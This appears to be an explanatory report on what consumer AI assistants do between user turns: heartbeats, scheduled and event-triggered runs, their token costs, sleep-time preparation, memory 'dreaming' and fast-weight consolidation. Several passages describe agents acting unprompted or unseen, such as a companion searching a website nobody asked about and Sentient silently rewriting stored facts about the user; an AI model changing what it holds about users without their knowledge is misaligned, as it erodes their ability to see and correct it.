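# Background cognition in consumer AI systems: what models do between user turns and what users see of it

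## What counts as AI activity between user turns

Background cognition in a consumer AI system is the work its language model does while no user message is waiting for an answer. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on one. In their first years, these assistants did almost nothing between messages. Background work became common in the paid versions during 2026. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI offers subscribers "dots", assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and look for ways to help before the user asks. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that the original pitch was that ChatGPT could keep working after the user had closed the app.

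"Cognition" here means information processing: reading stored text, drawing inferences from it, writing something down, or taking an action. It does not imply that the system experiences anything. Computer scientists have used the word this way for decades. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces the usage to "cognitive architectures" such as Soar and ACT-R, programs that stored facts separately from rules for acting and used both in an explicit decision cycle. Designers of language-model agents adopted this vocabulary.

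### A model computes only when a program calls it

In an ordinary chat, a program on the company's servers passes the conversation to the model, the model produces a reply, and the computation ends. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* sums up the company's contract with programmers as "one request, one model turn, and your application decides what happens next".

Nothing carries over inside the model from one request to the next. A programmer using the basic interface described in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* resends the whole conversation with every new message. The programmer can therefore add replies that Claude never wrote, and Claude will continue from them. OpenAI likewise calls each text request to its models "independent and stateless". Both companies can also store the conversation for the programmer, but storing it does not require running the model. When a new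 request continues a chain of stored responses, OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input.

*Interacting with Thoughtful AI* (Liu, Xia and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to help plan a surprise birthday party and gets a list of steps. Later the user realises that the restaurant has to be cheap, vegan and big enough for six. By then the model has stopped processing, so the user has to put the new details in a new message. The model does no work between its reply and that message, however long the gap.

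Between user turns, databases hold the text, and apps exchange small signals to confirm that they are still connected. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, treats these signals as infrastructure, separate from anything its agent does. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) inspected the code of twelve open-source projects, including Miru, a companion app. While the app is running, Miru adjusts internal variables for its own mood and the user's as the user's absence lengthens. If ordinary code makes these adjustments, they involve no activity by the model and fall outside this report's subject.

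### Runs, background runs and null cycles

A user turn is one message from the user and the model's reply. A run is one stretch of model work, from the event that starts it to when its results are saved. It may contain many calls to the model, such as one to choose a web search and another to read what the search returned. A background run is one that no user message started.

An always-on agent is an assistant that saves its state and runs each time a timer or other event triggers it. It computes only during those runs. Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) acknowledges that such an agent is "not actually always on" and that the phrase describes how the product feels to its user. The agent is "asleep" most of the time, which means that nothing calls the model and the agent uses no tokens, the units of text companies use to measure usage.

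Ding and colleagues define the term more broadly, based on persistence. An agent counts if what it stored earlier can affect what it does now, however rarely it runs. This would include a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks but runs only when a user sends a message. Anthropic also requires the agent to be proactive. That narrower definition is the useful one for studying activity between turns, because an agent can have a good memory and still do nothing until the next message.

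A null cycle is a background run that ends with nothing to report and no action taken. Suppose an assistant checks a mailbox every hour for a delivery notice. At two o'clock it finds none and stops. The assistant has still done work, and OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* warns that a completed task may use up part of a plan's allowance even when it posts no update. But the user sees the same thing they would have seen if the assistant had not run. A message, a status indicator or a log entry would make it a visible null cycle.

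### Five kinds of activity

The most obvious kind of activity is a long task that continues after the user leaves. In July 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which can spend hours on a project while the user is away from computer and phone, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. Someone might ask in the evening for a spreadsheet comparing three builders' quotes and collect it the next morning. Strictly, the night's work belongs to one very long user turn rather than a background run, because a user message started it. It matters here because the system reads and acts with nobody watching, much as it does in a true background run.

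A scheduled task runs at a time set in advance. OpenAI gives the example of a recurring reminder of a mother's birthday. Free ChatGPT users can run a recurring task at most once a day, and many paying users can run one up to once an hour.

An event can also start a run. A ChatGPT user can connect a Gmail account and have the model respond whenever a message arrives from a particular sender, for example by summarising each email from a child's school. Nobody knows in advance when or how often such runs will happen. OpenAI caps them at 30 an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's event-triggered tasks, and may group several events together.

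A periodic check also runs on a timer, but its purpose is to find out whether there is anything to do. For example, when a user writes "Let me know when my package is delivered", ChatGPT can set up an hourly Gmail check labeled "Package Delivery Watch". Some agents have a broader version called a heartbeat, in which the model runs in the background at regular intervals and checks whether anything needs attention.

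A periodic check is technically almost the same as a scheduled task. OpenClaw originally ran its periodic check, called a heartbeat, separately from its scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how the project retired that feature and turned each heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job. New users get one called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes. The main remaining difference is in the instructions, which tell the model to report only what needs attention and otherwise return a code that means it has nothing to report.

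Reflection with no task set is the oddest kind of activity and the hardest to find in everyday life. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. One had mentioned in passing her regret about a school she never attended. After a later scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website, though she had not asked it to. She knew that a program had woken it, but still felt that what it did next was its own choice. Feng and colleagues treat such reactions as the user's interpretation and draw no conclusion about consciousness.

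In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied the same situation under controlled conditions. He gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI a memory store, a way to message a human operator, and a prompt telling them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model went through three runs of ten cycles. The models depended on an outside program, which started each new cycle as soon as the last one ended and fed the model its own notes. In seven of the 18 runs, the model worked on projects, such as designing a routing algorithm modelled on ants. In four it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect training data and model design rather than self-awareness.

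"No task set" is also a matter of degree. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began because the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Nobody told the agent what to do, but it chose its jobs from built-in routines for patrol and self-improvement, under a policy that prohibited payments, publishing and destructive changes to the machine.

### Four tests

Since the kinds shade into one another, four questions do more to tell systems apart.

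*Did anything other than a user message start the run?* This question is about the immediate trigger. Somebody nearly always set the timer or connected the mailbox beforehand, and if that counted, there would be almost no background runs. Some cases are still awkward. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT can create a "Weekly finances update" when the user requested neither the update nor its schedule. OpenAI's help page has an entry for people who wonder where it came from.

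A system is self-paced if the model, rather than the user or a fixed timetable, chooses when it next runs or how long it works. Anthropic's *scheduled tasks* describes a loop command in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, that can work either way. If the user gives an interval, the loop runs at that interval. Otherwise, the model picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each pass, shorter while a software build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending. *Recurring Loops (/loop)*, from Nous Research, describes the same two options for the company's Hermes Agent. The companies limit this freedom; Anthropic's loop, for example, expires after seven days whatever delays the model picks.

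*Can the user see the run?* Seeing only its effects is not enough. Feng and colleagues read the code of Sentient, an open-source assistant, without running it. They found that its design allows it to merge duplicate records and resolve contradictions in what it has stored about the user while the user is away. Its answers may then change without the user being told why. By contrast, Claude Code's self-paced loop prints the delay before the next pass and the reason for it after every pass, and Hermes shows a countdown to its next pass.

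Background activities differ in whether they may end without delivering anything. A birthday reminder has to deliver a message, but a package watch that delivers nothing has usually done its job. For reflection, the answer depends on small details of wording. Szeider's prompt left the models free to do what they wanted, but it also told them that they "must proactively choose what to explore", which discourages stopping. The heartbeat in pulse, another companion in Feng and colleagues' sample, lists rest as an option beside exploration, creation and outreach, but even after a rest the program saves a short note on the interval for later heartbeats.

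The table gives the usual answers for each kind. Individual products depart from them, mostly in the middle two columns.

| Kind of activity | Started by something other than a user message? | Sets its own pace? | Can the user see the run? | May it end with nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long task after the user leaves | No | In part: the work takes as long as the model goes on | Usually, since the user is expecting a result | No |
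| Scheduled task | Yes, the clock | No | Yes, through the message it sends | Seldom |
| Event-triggered run | Yes, for example a new email | No, the events set it | When it posts something or asks for approval | Yes, if the instructions allow it |
| Periodic check | Yes, a timer | Usually not; self-paced loops do | Often only when it finds something | Yes, routinely |
| Reflection with no task set | Yes, a timer or the user's absence | Seldom | Varies, and often not | Only where the design offers rest |

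No row has an unqualified yes in every column. Claude Code's self-paced loop gets a yes in each when a programmer uses it to monitor something with little activity, such as a stalled build. A wake-up starts the pass, the model sets the next delay, the terminal shows a line about it, and there may be nothing else to report. But Claude Code is a tool for programmers, and the programmer has to start the loop.

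### Idle processing and the "thinking" shown during a reply

Many assistants display a word such as "Thinking", sometimes with a running summary, while the user waits for an answer. The display reflects chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its reply. OpenAI says the model uses the tokens in these steps "to plan a response". This happens within a user turn, between the user's message and the reply, so the display is not evidence of any activity after the reply.

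Idle processing is defined by when a run takes place, and any run, including a background check, can involve reasoning. OpenClaw has a setting for whether a job delivers that reasoning to the user along with the result. Stored reasoning can look like continued thought. Some OpenAI models can carry reasoning from earlier turns into the next request, but between requests it is only stored text. Claude Code keeps scheduled work separate from its replies by firing scheduled prompts only between the user's turns. A prompt that comes due during a reply waits until the model has finished.

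Liu and colleagues want to remove the boundary between what a system does during a turn and what it does between turns. They define "thoughtfulness" as a system's ability to generate, develop and selectively share its intermediate processes continuously over an interaction, including while the user is silent. Reasoning that stops when the reply arrives would not qualify. The main working example in their position paper is a framework called Inner Thoughts, in which the model produces unspoken thoughts during a live conversation and then judges whether any are worth saying. The framework covers pauses within a conversation but not the hours after it ends.

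## How an idle model is woken, and what each waking costs

Once a conversation has gone quiet, a language model runs again only when another program calls it. *Autonomous agents that sleep*, by veelenga, calls this program the controller. It is a small, ordinary program that keeps the lasting records, receives outside events and calls the agent for one turn per event. The agent does the work, returns a line of status and exits. veelenga objects to the more obvious design, in which the agent itself loops and waits, because it puts the long-lived part of the system where it costs most to run and where a crash can wipe it out.

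Anthropic divides the system around the model into an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Together, these control when the agent wakes, what it remembers from earlier runs, what it may do and how its work reaches the user.

### One run, from event to sleep

Suppose a tenant has asked an assistant to watch for her landlord's reply about a broken boiler. When the reply arrives at 3:12 p.m., the mail service sends a notice to a web address belonging to the assistant. A small program there, called a handler, writes the notice into a database table called the event inbox. A background program called a worker finds the new row and starts the agent.

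Having the mail service call the agent directly would be simpler, but Anthropic warns that two events arriving together could then start competing runs. If the landlord sends a second email a few seconds after the first, two copies of the agent might read the same notes, find no record of a message to the tenant, and both send her one. The duplicate would only annoy her, but if the agent may also answer the landlord, the two copies could accept different dates for the plumber.

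Direct calls can also lose events. If the agent's program crashes halfway through one, there may be no other record that the email came. An inbox keeps the event in a row marked unfinished, so the worker can try again. It can also discard duplicate notices from the mail service.

Restarting from the beginning after a crash is also risky, because the agent may repeat something it has already sent. Anthropic deals with this by writing each step to a session log kept outside the program that runs the agent. After a crash, a new copy of the program fetches the log and resumes from the last recorded event. An action that took effect just before the crash, but before it was logged, could presumably still happen twice.

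In the tenant's case, nothing crashes. The worker opens a session, the transcript that will hold the run's messages and tool calls, and adds anything in the agent's memory about the boiler. The model reads the email, which says a plumber can come on Thursday morning. Its permissions determine whether it may accept the appointment or needs the tenant's approval first. It writes her a message, which goes to the outbox for delivery.

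A separate delivery queue saves money when an alert fails to send. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents a version of that assistant in which the system itself owned and scheduled each heartbeat as a job. Once an alert had entered the queue, the queue handled any further attempts to send it, and the model did not have to produce it again. But if the messaging channel was unavailable before the alert reached the queue, OpenClaw ran the whole check again a minute later, which meant paying for another model call.

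Before going idle again, the agent saves a record of what happened. It might also set a timer for Thursday at noon to check whether the plumber came. The timer has to be in permanent storage. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for programmers who host agents on its servers, explains that an idle agent's stored schedules survive a shutdown, but timers held only in the computer's memory do not.

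Cloudflare typically removes an agent from memory after 70 to 140 seconds without a request, message or alarm, according to its *Agents SDK v0.7.0*. A model can take longer than that to finish a piece of work, so the software keeps the agent in memory by setting an alarm every 30 seconds until the work is done. Cloudflare calls this alarm a heartbeat. Unlike the heartbeats described below, it doesn't run a model or use tokens.

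### Four kinds of trigger

A fixed schedule is the simplest trigger. Anthropic's *Automate work with scheduled tasks* covers Claude Code tasks that run hourly, nightly or weekly, or once at a chosen time. In one example, the model reads the problem reports filed since the last run every weeknight, labels them, assigns each to somebody and posts a summary for the morning. These tasks run on Anthropic's servers, so they work even when the programmer's laptop is closed. A heartbeat in Nous Research's Hermes Agent, by contrast, fires only while the program it belongs to is running.

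Schedules suit work that can wait. *The Two Claude Code Schedulers That Run on Your Machine*, by rickhigh, describes a programmer who wanted to check a server every five minutes but found that the cloud scheduler had a one-hour minimum.

An outside event can start a run without waiting for the next scheduled time. The same Claude Code tasks can start when another program calls a web address or when something happens in a code repository. One task can combine triggers, so a code review might run nightly and also whenever somebody proposes a change. The number of runs then depends on outside events, which can trigger too many. OpenClaw required at least 30 seconds between the event-driven runs that its heartbeat system handled, and it held back further runs after five starts within a minute.

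An event trigger can't wake the agent if the event never happens, though. If the landlord never replies, no email arrives, so only a timer can wake the agent to check for the missing reply.

OpenClaw's heartbeat woke the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if the user had connected the assistant through an Anthropic login. Hermes has no default interval. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the user gives it an instruction and an interval of at least a minute. For example, a user could have it check a software deployment every ten minutes and report meaningful changes.

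The two systems differ in what they do when a heartbeat check comes due while the agent is busy. Hermes delays the check until the session is idle and handles any waiting user message first. If several checks come due during a long job, it runs only one afterwards. OpenClaw skipped an ordinary check and waited for the next scheduled one, so a user chatting at two o'clock would get no check until half past.

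The fourth trigger is a wake time that the model sets itself, as in Claude Code's self-paced loop. This improves on a fixed heartbeat only if the model can tell when something is about to happen. Suppose a software build takes 20 minutes and the rest of the day is quiet. A model that checks every minute during the build and hourly otherwise runs about 44 times that day, slightly less often than with a 30-minute heartbeat. News during the build waits half a minute on average instead of 15 minutes, but something unexpected in the quiet period waits half an hour on average, twice as long as with the heartbeat.

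The model in that loop repeats one check and adjusts the time between checks, but an agent can also choose a date for the next stage of a longer job. *Loops* (Vonk, 2026) retells an example from an engineer at Ramp, a financial technology company, who described it in a conversation published by Anthropic. Ramp's agent builds an experiment in the company's product and gets the code accepted. It then schedules itself to run again the next day, to check that the experiment is reaching users in the intended proportions. If it is, the agent shows the experiment to more people, and weeks later it runs again to submit the winning version. The engineer approved the first change and says that everything afterwards ran without him. This is one anecdote from a satisfied customer, but no fixed timetable would have suited the job it describes.

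### Joining the conversation or starting afresh

Every run needs a session, whatever triggered it. The run can join the user's existing conversation or start a new one, and the choice affects what information the model has and how much the run costs.

Hermes has both heartbeats and scheduled jobs. A heartbeat enters the current conversation as if the user had typed the instruction again. The model can see everything that came before, so an instruction such as "keep an eye on that" makes sense. A scheduled job starts a new session every time it runs, so its instruction has to be complete in itself. Each conversation can have only one heartbeat, but there is no limit on the number of scheduled jobs.

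OpenClaw's heartbeat also ran in the main conversation unless the user changed the setting. The project estimated that sending the full conversation used about 100,000 tokens per run, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a new session. Rereading a long history every half hour can also mislead the model, so OpenClaw's default instruction was not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats.

Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes "context rot", the steady decline in a model's performance as its context window (the maximum amount of text it can take in at once) fills up. A background check recorded in the conversation adds text to that window, and so contributes a little to the decline. OpenClaw hid its heartbeat instructions and empty results from the chat display, but the transcript could still contain them.

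OpenClaw let users assign a cheaper model to the heartbeat, but when the heartbeat shared a conversation with the user, that model could stay in place for the user's next message. If the model could take in only 32,000 tokens, a longer conversation didn't fit and the user got an error. Running the heartbeat in its own session avoided the problem.

A new session has the opposite weakness, because the model starts with no memory of earlier runs. Osmani borrows Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. OpenClaw kept a private checklist for each heartbeat and added it to the instruction at every run. The model could rewrite the checklist during a run to leave instructions for the next one. When a run produced a meaningful result but sent no message, OpenClaw gave the model a short record of it at the next user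 turn, but it kept only the latest such result.

For most household monitoring tasks, a new session with good notes seems the better choice. The tenant's assistant needs to know the landlord's address and what the tenant wants to hear about, but not the recipe she asked for on Sunday.

### What a 30-minute heartbeat costs

A heartbeat every 30 minutes means 48 runs a day. If each run sends the model 20,000 tokens, which is between OpenClaw's figures for a new session and a full conversation, the total is 960,000 tokens a day, or 28.8 million in 30 days. This is a low estimate for an agent that uses tools, because each further model call within a run sends the text again. It also leaves out the model's replies, which are short when there is nothing to report.

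Prices differ widely between models. At a round $1 per million input tokens, the month of heartbeats costs $28.80, and at $5 per million it costs $144. Even the lower figure is more than a $20 monthly subscription, and it doesn't include the cost of answering the subscriber's own questions. The heartbeats alone would use up the $20 at about 69 cents per million tokens.

Caching can greatly reduce this cost. Much of the input is the same in every run, and a provider can store the model's intermediate results for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt begins the same way. Suppose 18,000 of the 20,000 tokens come from the cache at a tenth of the normal price. Each run then costs the same as 3,800 full-price tokens, and the monthly total is $5.47, excluding any charge for cache storage. Hermes adds its heartbeat as an ordinary message at the end of the conversation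 and leaves the earlier instructions and tool list unchanged, because a change near the beginning would make the cached results unusable.

Lee Robinson of SpaceX told a Stanford class that for agents with very long conversations, a prompt that misses the cache amounts to a bug, according to 赵's Chinese-language report *AI时代，每个新产品“不做Agent入口，就沦为其他Agent的数据”*. He also advised condensing a long conversation before the cache expires. The model has to read the whole conversation to summarise it, and this costs less while the conversation is still cached.

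If the cached material expires in less than 30 minutes, every heartbeat run costs the full price and the bill returns to $28.80.

Scheduled checks also delay the model's response to events. With a check every 30 minutes, an event can wait up to 30 minutes to be noticed. If events are equally likely at every moment, the average wait is half the interval, or 15 minutes. Halving the interval halves the average wait but doubles the number of runs. The table again assumes 20,000 tokens per run at $1 per million tokens, without caching.

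| Interval | Runs a day | Average wait | Tokens in 30 days | Cost in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 24 | 30 minutes | 14.4 million | $14.40 |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 15 minutes | 28.8 million | $28.80 |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 7.5 minutes | 57.6 million | $57.60 |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 2.5 minutes | 172.8 million | $172.80 |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 30 seconds | 864 million | $864.00 |

Average wait multiplied by cost is the same in every row, so halving the wait doubles the cost. Shortening the interval from 60 minutes to 30 costs an extra $14.40 and cuts the average wait by 15 minutes, or 96 cents per minute saved. Going from 30 to 15 costs $3.84 per minute saved, and each further halving quadruples the cost per minute saved.

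With caching, the monthly cost may not rise in proportion to the number of wakings. If the cache lasted a little over five minutes after each use, a five-minute heartbeat would keep it warm and cost $32.83 a month. A 30-minute heartbeat would miss the cache every time and cost $28.80, so checking six times as often would add only about four dollars a month.

An event trigger avoids the trade-off because it wakes the model only when an event occurs, and does so almost at once. If the tenant gets three relevant emails a day, three runs use 60,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the heartbeat uses. Above 48 events a day, the trigger uses more tokens than checking the mailbox every half hour. A busy mailbox could easily pass that number if every message woke the model, which is a good reason to filter by sender first.

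### Making each waking cheaper

Most checks find nothing new, and ordinary code can often determine that without a model. An earlier version of OpenClaw's heartbeat let users list several checks with separate intervals, such as urgent email every 30 minutes and the calendar every two hours. The program included only the checks that were due in the prompt, and if none were due, it skipped the model call. It also skipped the call if the user's checklist contained only headings or blank lines. But if the checklist did not exist, the run went ahead and the model decided what to do.

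Claude Code also has a tool called Monitor, which runs a script in the background and passes each line of its output to the model, so the model doesn't have to keep checking. Anthropic says this often uses fewer tokens than repeated checks. If code could rule out 44 of the 48 daily runs, the example's monthly bill would fall from $28.80 to $2.40. But code finds only what somebody thought to look for. A script that looks for emails from the landlord will probably miss one from his sister saying that he is in hospital.

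A smaller model costs less per token and still does some reading. OpenClaw's example was the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which can run on the user's own computer with no charge per token. Anthropic credits the revival of always-on agents partly to models getting better at understanding what users want and knowing when to check in with them, but a very small model lacks much of this ability. Anthropic also credits the falling price of capable models. On one benchmark of long programming tasks, the price of a solved task fell by 78% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, while everyday work became 40% cheaper. A cheap model for routine checks may therefore become less necessary.

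Shortening the context saves the most in OpenClaw's case. At 100,000 tokens per run, a 30-minute heartbeat would use 144 million tokens in 30 days, or $144 at the assumed price. At 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per run, it would cost between $2.88 and $7.20. Users could save more by leaving out the workspace files normally loaded at the start of a run. Robinson described a related method for heavy jobs, in which the main agent keeps its own conversation short by passing the work to helper agents with fresh contexts. His agents also try the cheapest or most reliable way to find something out, starting with past conversations, and interrupt the user only when everything else has failed.

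The crudest way to cut the bill is to set quiet hours. A heartbeat that runs only from nine in the morning until ten at night makes 26 runs a day instead of 48, which lowers the bill to $15.60. Missing a check at four in the morning matters only if something is urgent. But the average wait over the whole day rises from 15 minutes to nearly three hours, almost entirely because events that arrive at night wait until morning.

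Some agents also need their own computer to run programs or keep files, and it can cost more than the model. Visual Summary's *Claude Managed Agents* prices Anthropic's hosted agents at $0.08 per hour of running time. At that rate, running the computer continuously for 30 days would cost $57.60, twice as much as the heartbeat's tokens. Running it only for the 48 daily checks, at a minute each, would cost $1.92. Suspending the computer between checks adds a short delay at each waking, because the agent has to reconnect to its outside tools. By default, Cloudflare's software waits up to ten seconds for those connections before it passes a chat message to the model.

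## What a model does with idle time

Besides checking for news, a model can use a background run to prepare for questions the user has not asked yet or to reorganise its notes from earlier conversations. Researchers have also left models running with no task and recorded what the models did.

### Preparing before the question arrives

Suppose a tenant uploads a 40-page lease on Monday and asks about it on Thursday. An ordinary assistant doesn't start reasoning about the lease until she asks, so she has to wait while it does. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested having a model reason about stored context before the user asks a question. They call this reasoning sleep-time compute.

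Ordinarily the model gets the context c (here, the lease) and the question q together, and reasons towards the answer a with a budget of B tokens. Lin and colleagues write this as T_B(q, c) → a. In their method, the model uses the idle period to turn the context into a richer version, S(c) → c′. When the question arrives, the model works from c′ with a much smaller budget b, written T_b(q, c′) → a.

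The preparation step S is only a prompt for the model to draw inferences from c and write them into a block of memory, which the model can revise as often as necessary. The result is ordinary text, and the model does not change.

One test problem comes from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. The model first receives the rules of a game as context. Alice and Bob take turns removing either one or four counters from a stack, Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A later question asks how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win. Before the question arrives, the model can already work out that Bob wins when the size is a multiple of five, or two more than a multiple of five. It then only has to count 404 sizes of the first kind and 405 of the second, for a total of 809.

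Lin and colleagues split existing problems in this way, using 60 contest problems from the AIME and 7,500 school arithmetic problems from GSM-Symbolic. They ran the arithmetic problems on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and the contest problems on o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all of which are now old models. With preparation, the models needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question to reach the same accuracy, except for o1, which gained little.

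More preparation generally improved accuracy. When Lin and colleagues had the models write several versions of c′, or reason harder while writing one, accuracy rose by up to 13% on the arithmetic and 18% on the contest problems for a similar number of tokens at question time. But five versions generally worked better than ten, and when the model could use many tokens after the question, skipping the preparation gave slightly better results on the arithmetic. Lin and colleagues suspect that c′ then distracts the model with inferences unrelated to the question.

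Another experiment was closer to real work. An agent explored a code repository in advance, then had to make a change involving at least three files. It was scored only on whether it edited the right files, not on whether the code worked. At low budgets, preparation cut the tokens needed once the task arrived by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of five on the mathematics problems. At high budgets the unprepared agent did better, perhaps because the prepared one had looked at more files and tended to edit too many.

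### When preparation pays for itself

Preparation uses tokens too, so a fivefold saving at question time may not reduce the total. Preparation becomes worthwhile when several questions share one context. To measure this, Lin and colleagues had o3-mini write about ten extra questions for each arithmetic context. They priced tokens used while the user waits at ten times the rate of idle-time tokens, because computing tuned for fast replies can cost roughly that much more. On that assumption, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions shared a context, compared with the single-question baseline.

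The break-even point is easy to derive. Let preparation take P tokens, and let a token spent while the user waits be worth t idle tokens. Without preparation, N questions cost NtB. With it, they cost P + Ntb. The second sum is smaller when

N > P / (t(B − b)).

Suppose preparing the lease takes 10,000 tokens and reduces the work per question from 2,000 tokens to 400.

| Value of a waiting-time token (t) | Break-even N | Whole questions needed |
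|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.125 | 4 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 7 |

The tenant has to ask only one question for the preparation to recover its cost at t = 10, but seven at t = 1. The t = 1 case applies to anyone who pays the same price for every token, as in the heartbeat calculations above, unless they also value not having to wait.

If the user never asks a question about a document, the 10,000 tokens used to prepare it are wasted. Even at t = 10, if the user asks at most one question per document, preparation saves more than it uses only when more than 62.5% of the documents get a question. If the assistant prepares 20 documents overnight and the user asks about only one, it uses 200,000 tokens and saves the equivalent of 16,000.

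Preparation also goes out of date, much sooner for a mailbox that changes hourly than for a lease that stays the same for a year. If the assistant redoes its preparation every night for two weeks, it uses 140,000 tokens, and at t = 10 the user has to ask at least nine questions in that time to justify them.

The formula also holds only if every question benefits. If only a fraction r of them do, and the rest still need the full budget, the break-even number becomes P / (rt(B − b)). If r is one half, the break-even numbers for the lease double to 1.25 questions at t = 10 and 12.5 at t = 1.

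The size of r depends on how easily the model can guess what the user will ask. Lin and colleagues used another model, Llama 2 70B, to estimate how probable each arithmetic question was given its context, and sorted the questions into five groups by this estimate. The advantage of preparation grew as the questions became more predictable, but the predictable questions were also simpler, which may explain some of the effect. The method suits a lease, because tenants mostly ask about notice, repairs and the deposit. It suits a connected mailbox less well, because the user could ask about anything in it.

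### Rewriting stored notes

In memory consolidation, a model rewrites stored notes or past conversations in the background to make them shorter or better organized. This resembles sleep-time compute, but the result has to be useful in every later conversation rather than for questions about one document.

An agent that takes notes as it works has to guess what will matter later. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Anthropic's research, describes a note as a kind of prediction, since the model writes it before seeing what happens next. A later run can read the whole record with hindsight.

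Anthropic sells a feature that does this, called "dreaming", which it announced at its developer conference in May (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, dreaming is a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganises the memory. Developers who build on Claude Managed Agents choose whether it changes the memory automatically or only after someone reviews the changes. People who use the finished app may never hear about that choice.

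In November, Anthropic published experiments in *The components of agent memory* (2026), some of them using the video game Pokémon Red, in which players collect badges. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* that the older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately. After 10,000 steps it had 413 memory files and one badge, and it was spending much of its effort searching the files. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans, strategies and verified rules, and won four badges. This is weak evidence for short notes, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have played better with any notes.

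In another episode from the same game, Claude had written down the wrong location for a building and kept falling into the same trap because it relied on the note. While dreaming, it compared the note with the original log of play, then found and corrected the mistake. Afterwards it got past that stage.

Dreaming can also produce a wiki, a set of linked pages arranged by topic. In a test with 25 questions about company documents, Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with a wiki and a search tool, and 53% with search alone, according to the Korean summary *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). With so few questions, the eight-point difference is weak evidence. On another task, which usually required finding only a single document, the wiki did not clearly help, and the model still used tokens to build and maintain it. 杨 reports that when an agent loads too many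 notes at the start of every session, they use up tokens and make the model worse at following instructions.

### Changing the network's own state

A model has to reread its notes each time. A more radical approach stores the experience inside the network. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes models built to do this when their context window fills up.

Most language models keep a cache with an entry for every token they have read, so the cache grows with the text. Some newer designs add "fast weights", a grid of numbers whose size never changes and which the model overwrites as it reads. A simple version of the update is

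S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t v_t k_tᵀ.

Here S is the grid, not the preparation step above. k works like a label for the current token, and v works like its content. The factor α makes older material fade, and β sets how strongly the new pair is added. The model's trained weights do not change.

In Lee and colleagues' design, a full window triggers a "sleep". The model stops taking in new text, rereads the window's contents N times, updates the fast weights on each pass and then clears the cache. Later it must answer from the fast weights in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. With N = 1, the model is an ordinary model of this mixed type.

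In one experiment, small models worked on a puzzle based on Rule 110, a simple rule that turns one row of zeros and ones into the next. Each model read four rows of 24 digits, losing access to each row after reading it, and then had to give the first digit of each row after 32 applications of the rule. Guessing gets all four digits right about 6% of the time. The model with one pass got them all right about 10% of the time, the model with two passes about 20%, and the models with three or four passes more than 30%. All the models had the same amount to store, so the extra passes must have helped them compute.

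The effect also appeared in larger models on written arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant detail. On problems with six operations, four passes raised the accuracy of Ouro, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, from 42% to 62%. Six passes raised the accuracy of Jet-Nemotron, which has two billion parameters, from 74% to 81%. The gains were smaller on problems with eight operations, where Ouro improved from 21% to 27% and Jet-Nemotron from 35% to 39%.

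In these arithmetic tests, the question came before the text, so the model could use it to guide consolidation. Another task better matches an idle assistant's situation. The model read a shuffled list of arrows linking up to 75 points in a ring, and only then received the starting point and the number of arrows to follow. More passes helped here too, and only the model with four passes began to make progress on 16-arrow questions within the training budget. But training compute grows roughly in proportion to N, and the method requires a model trained for it. The sleep also begins when the context window is full, whether or not the user has gone away.

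Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, introduces a related idea, a sleep phase meant to let a model keep learning new facts after release without forgetting what it already knew. Lee and colleagues say earlier work from the same group combined reinforcement learning with adding parameters, training one model to imitate another, and generating synthetic data.

A user can read what an assistant has consolidated into notes, but not what it has consolidated into fast weights, which have no separate line for each fact. If the assistant has written down the wrong landlord in a note, she can find the line and correct it, provided the product shows it to her.

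### How errors harden

Suppose the tenant asks for a cake recipe without nuts because a friend is coming to tea. The assistant notes that she wanted a nut-free cake for a guest. A later rewrite shortens this to "prefers nut-free recipes", and the next changes it to "has a nut allergy". From then on the assistant suggests only nut-free food, and she sees no reason to object. When the model next reviews its records, it finds two months of nut-free recipes, which seem to confirm the allergy.

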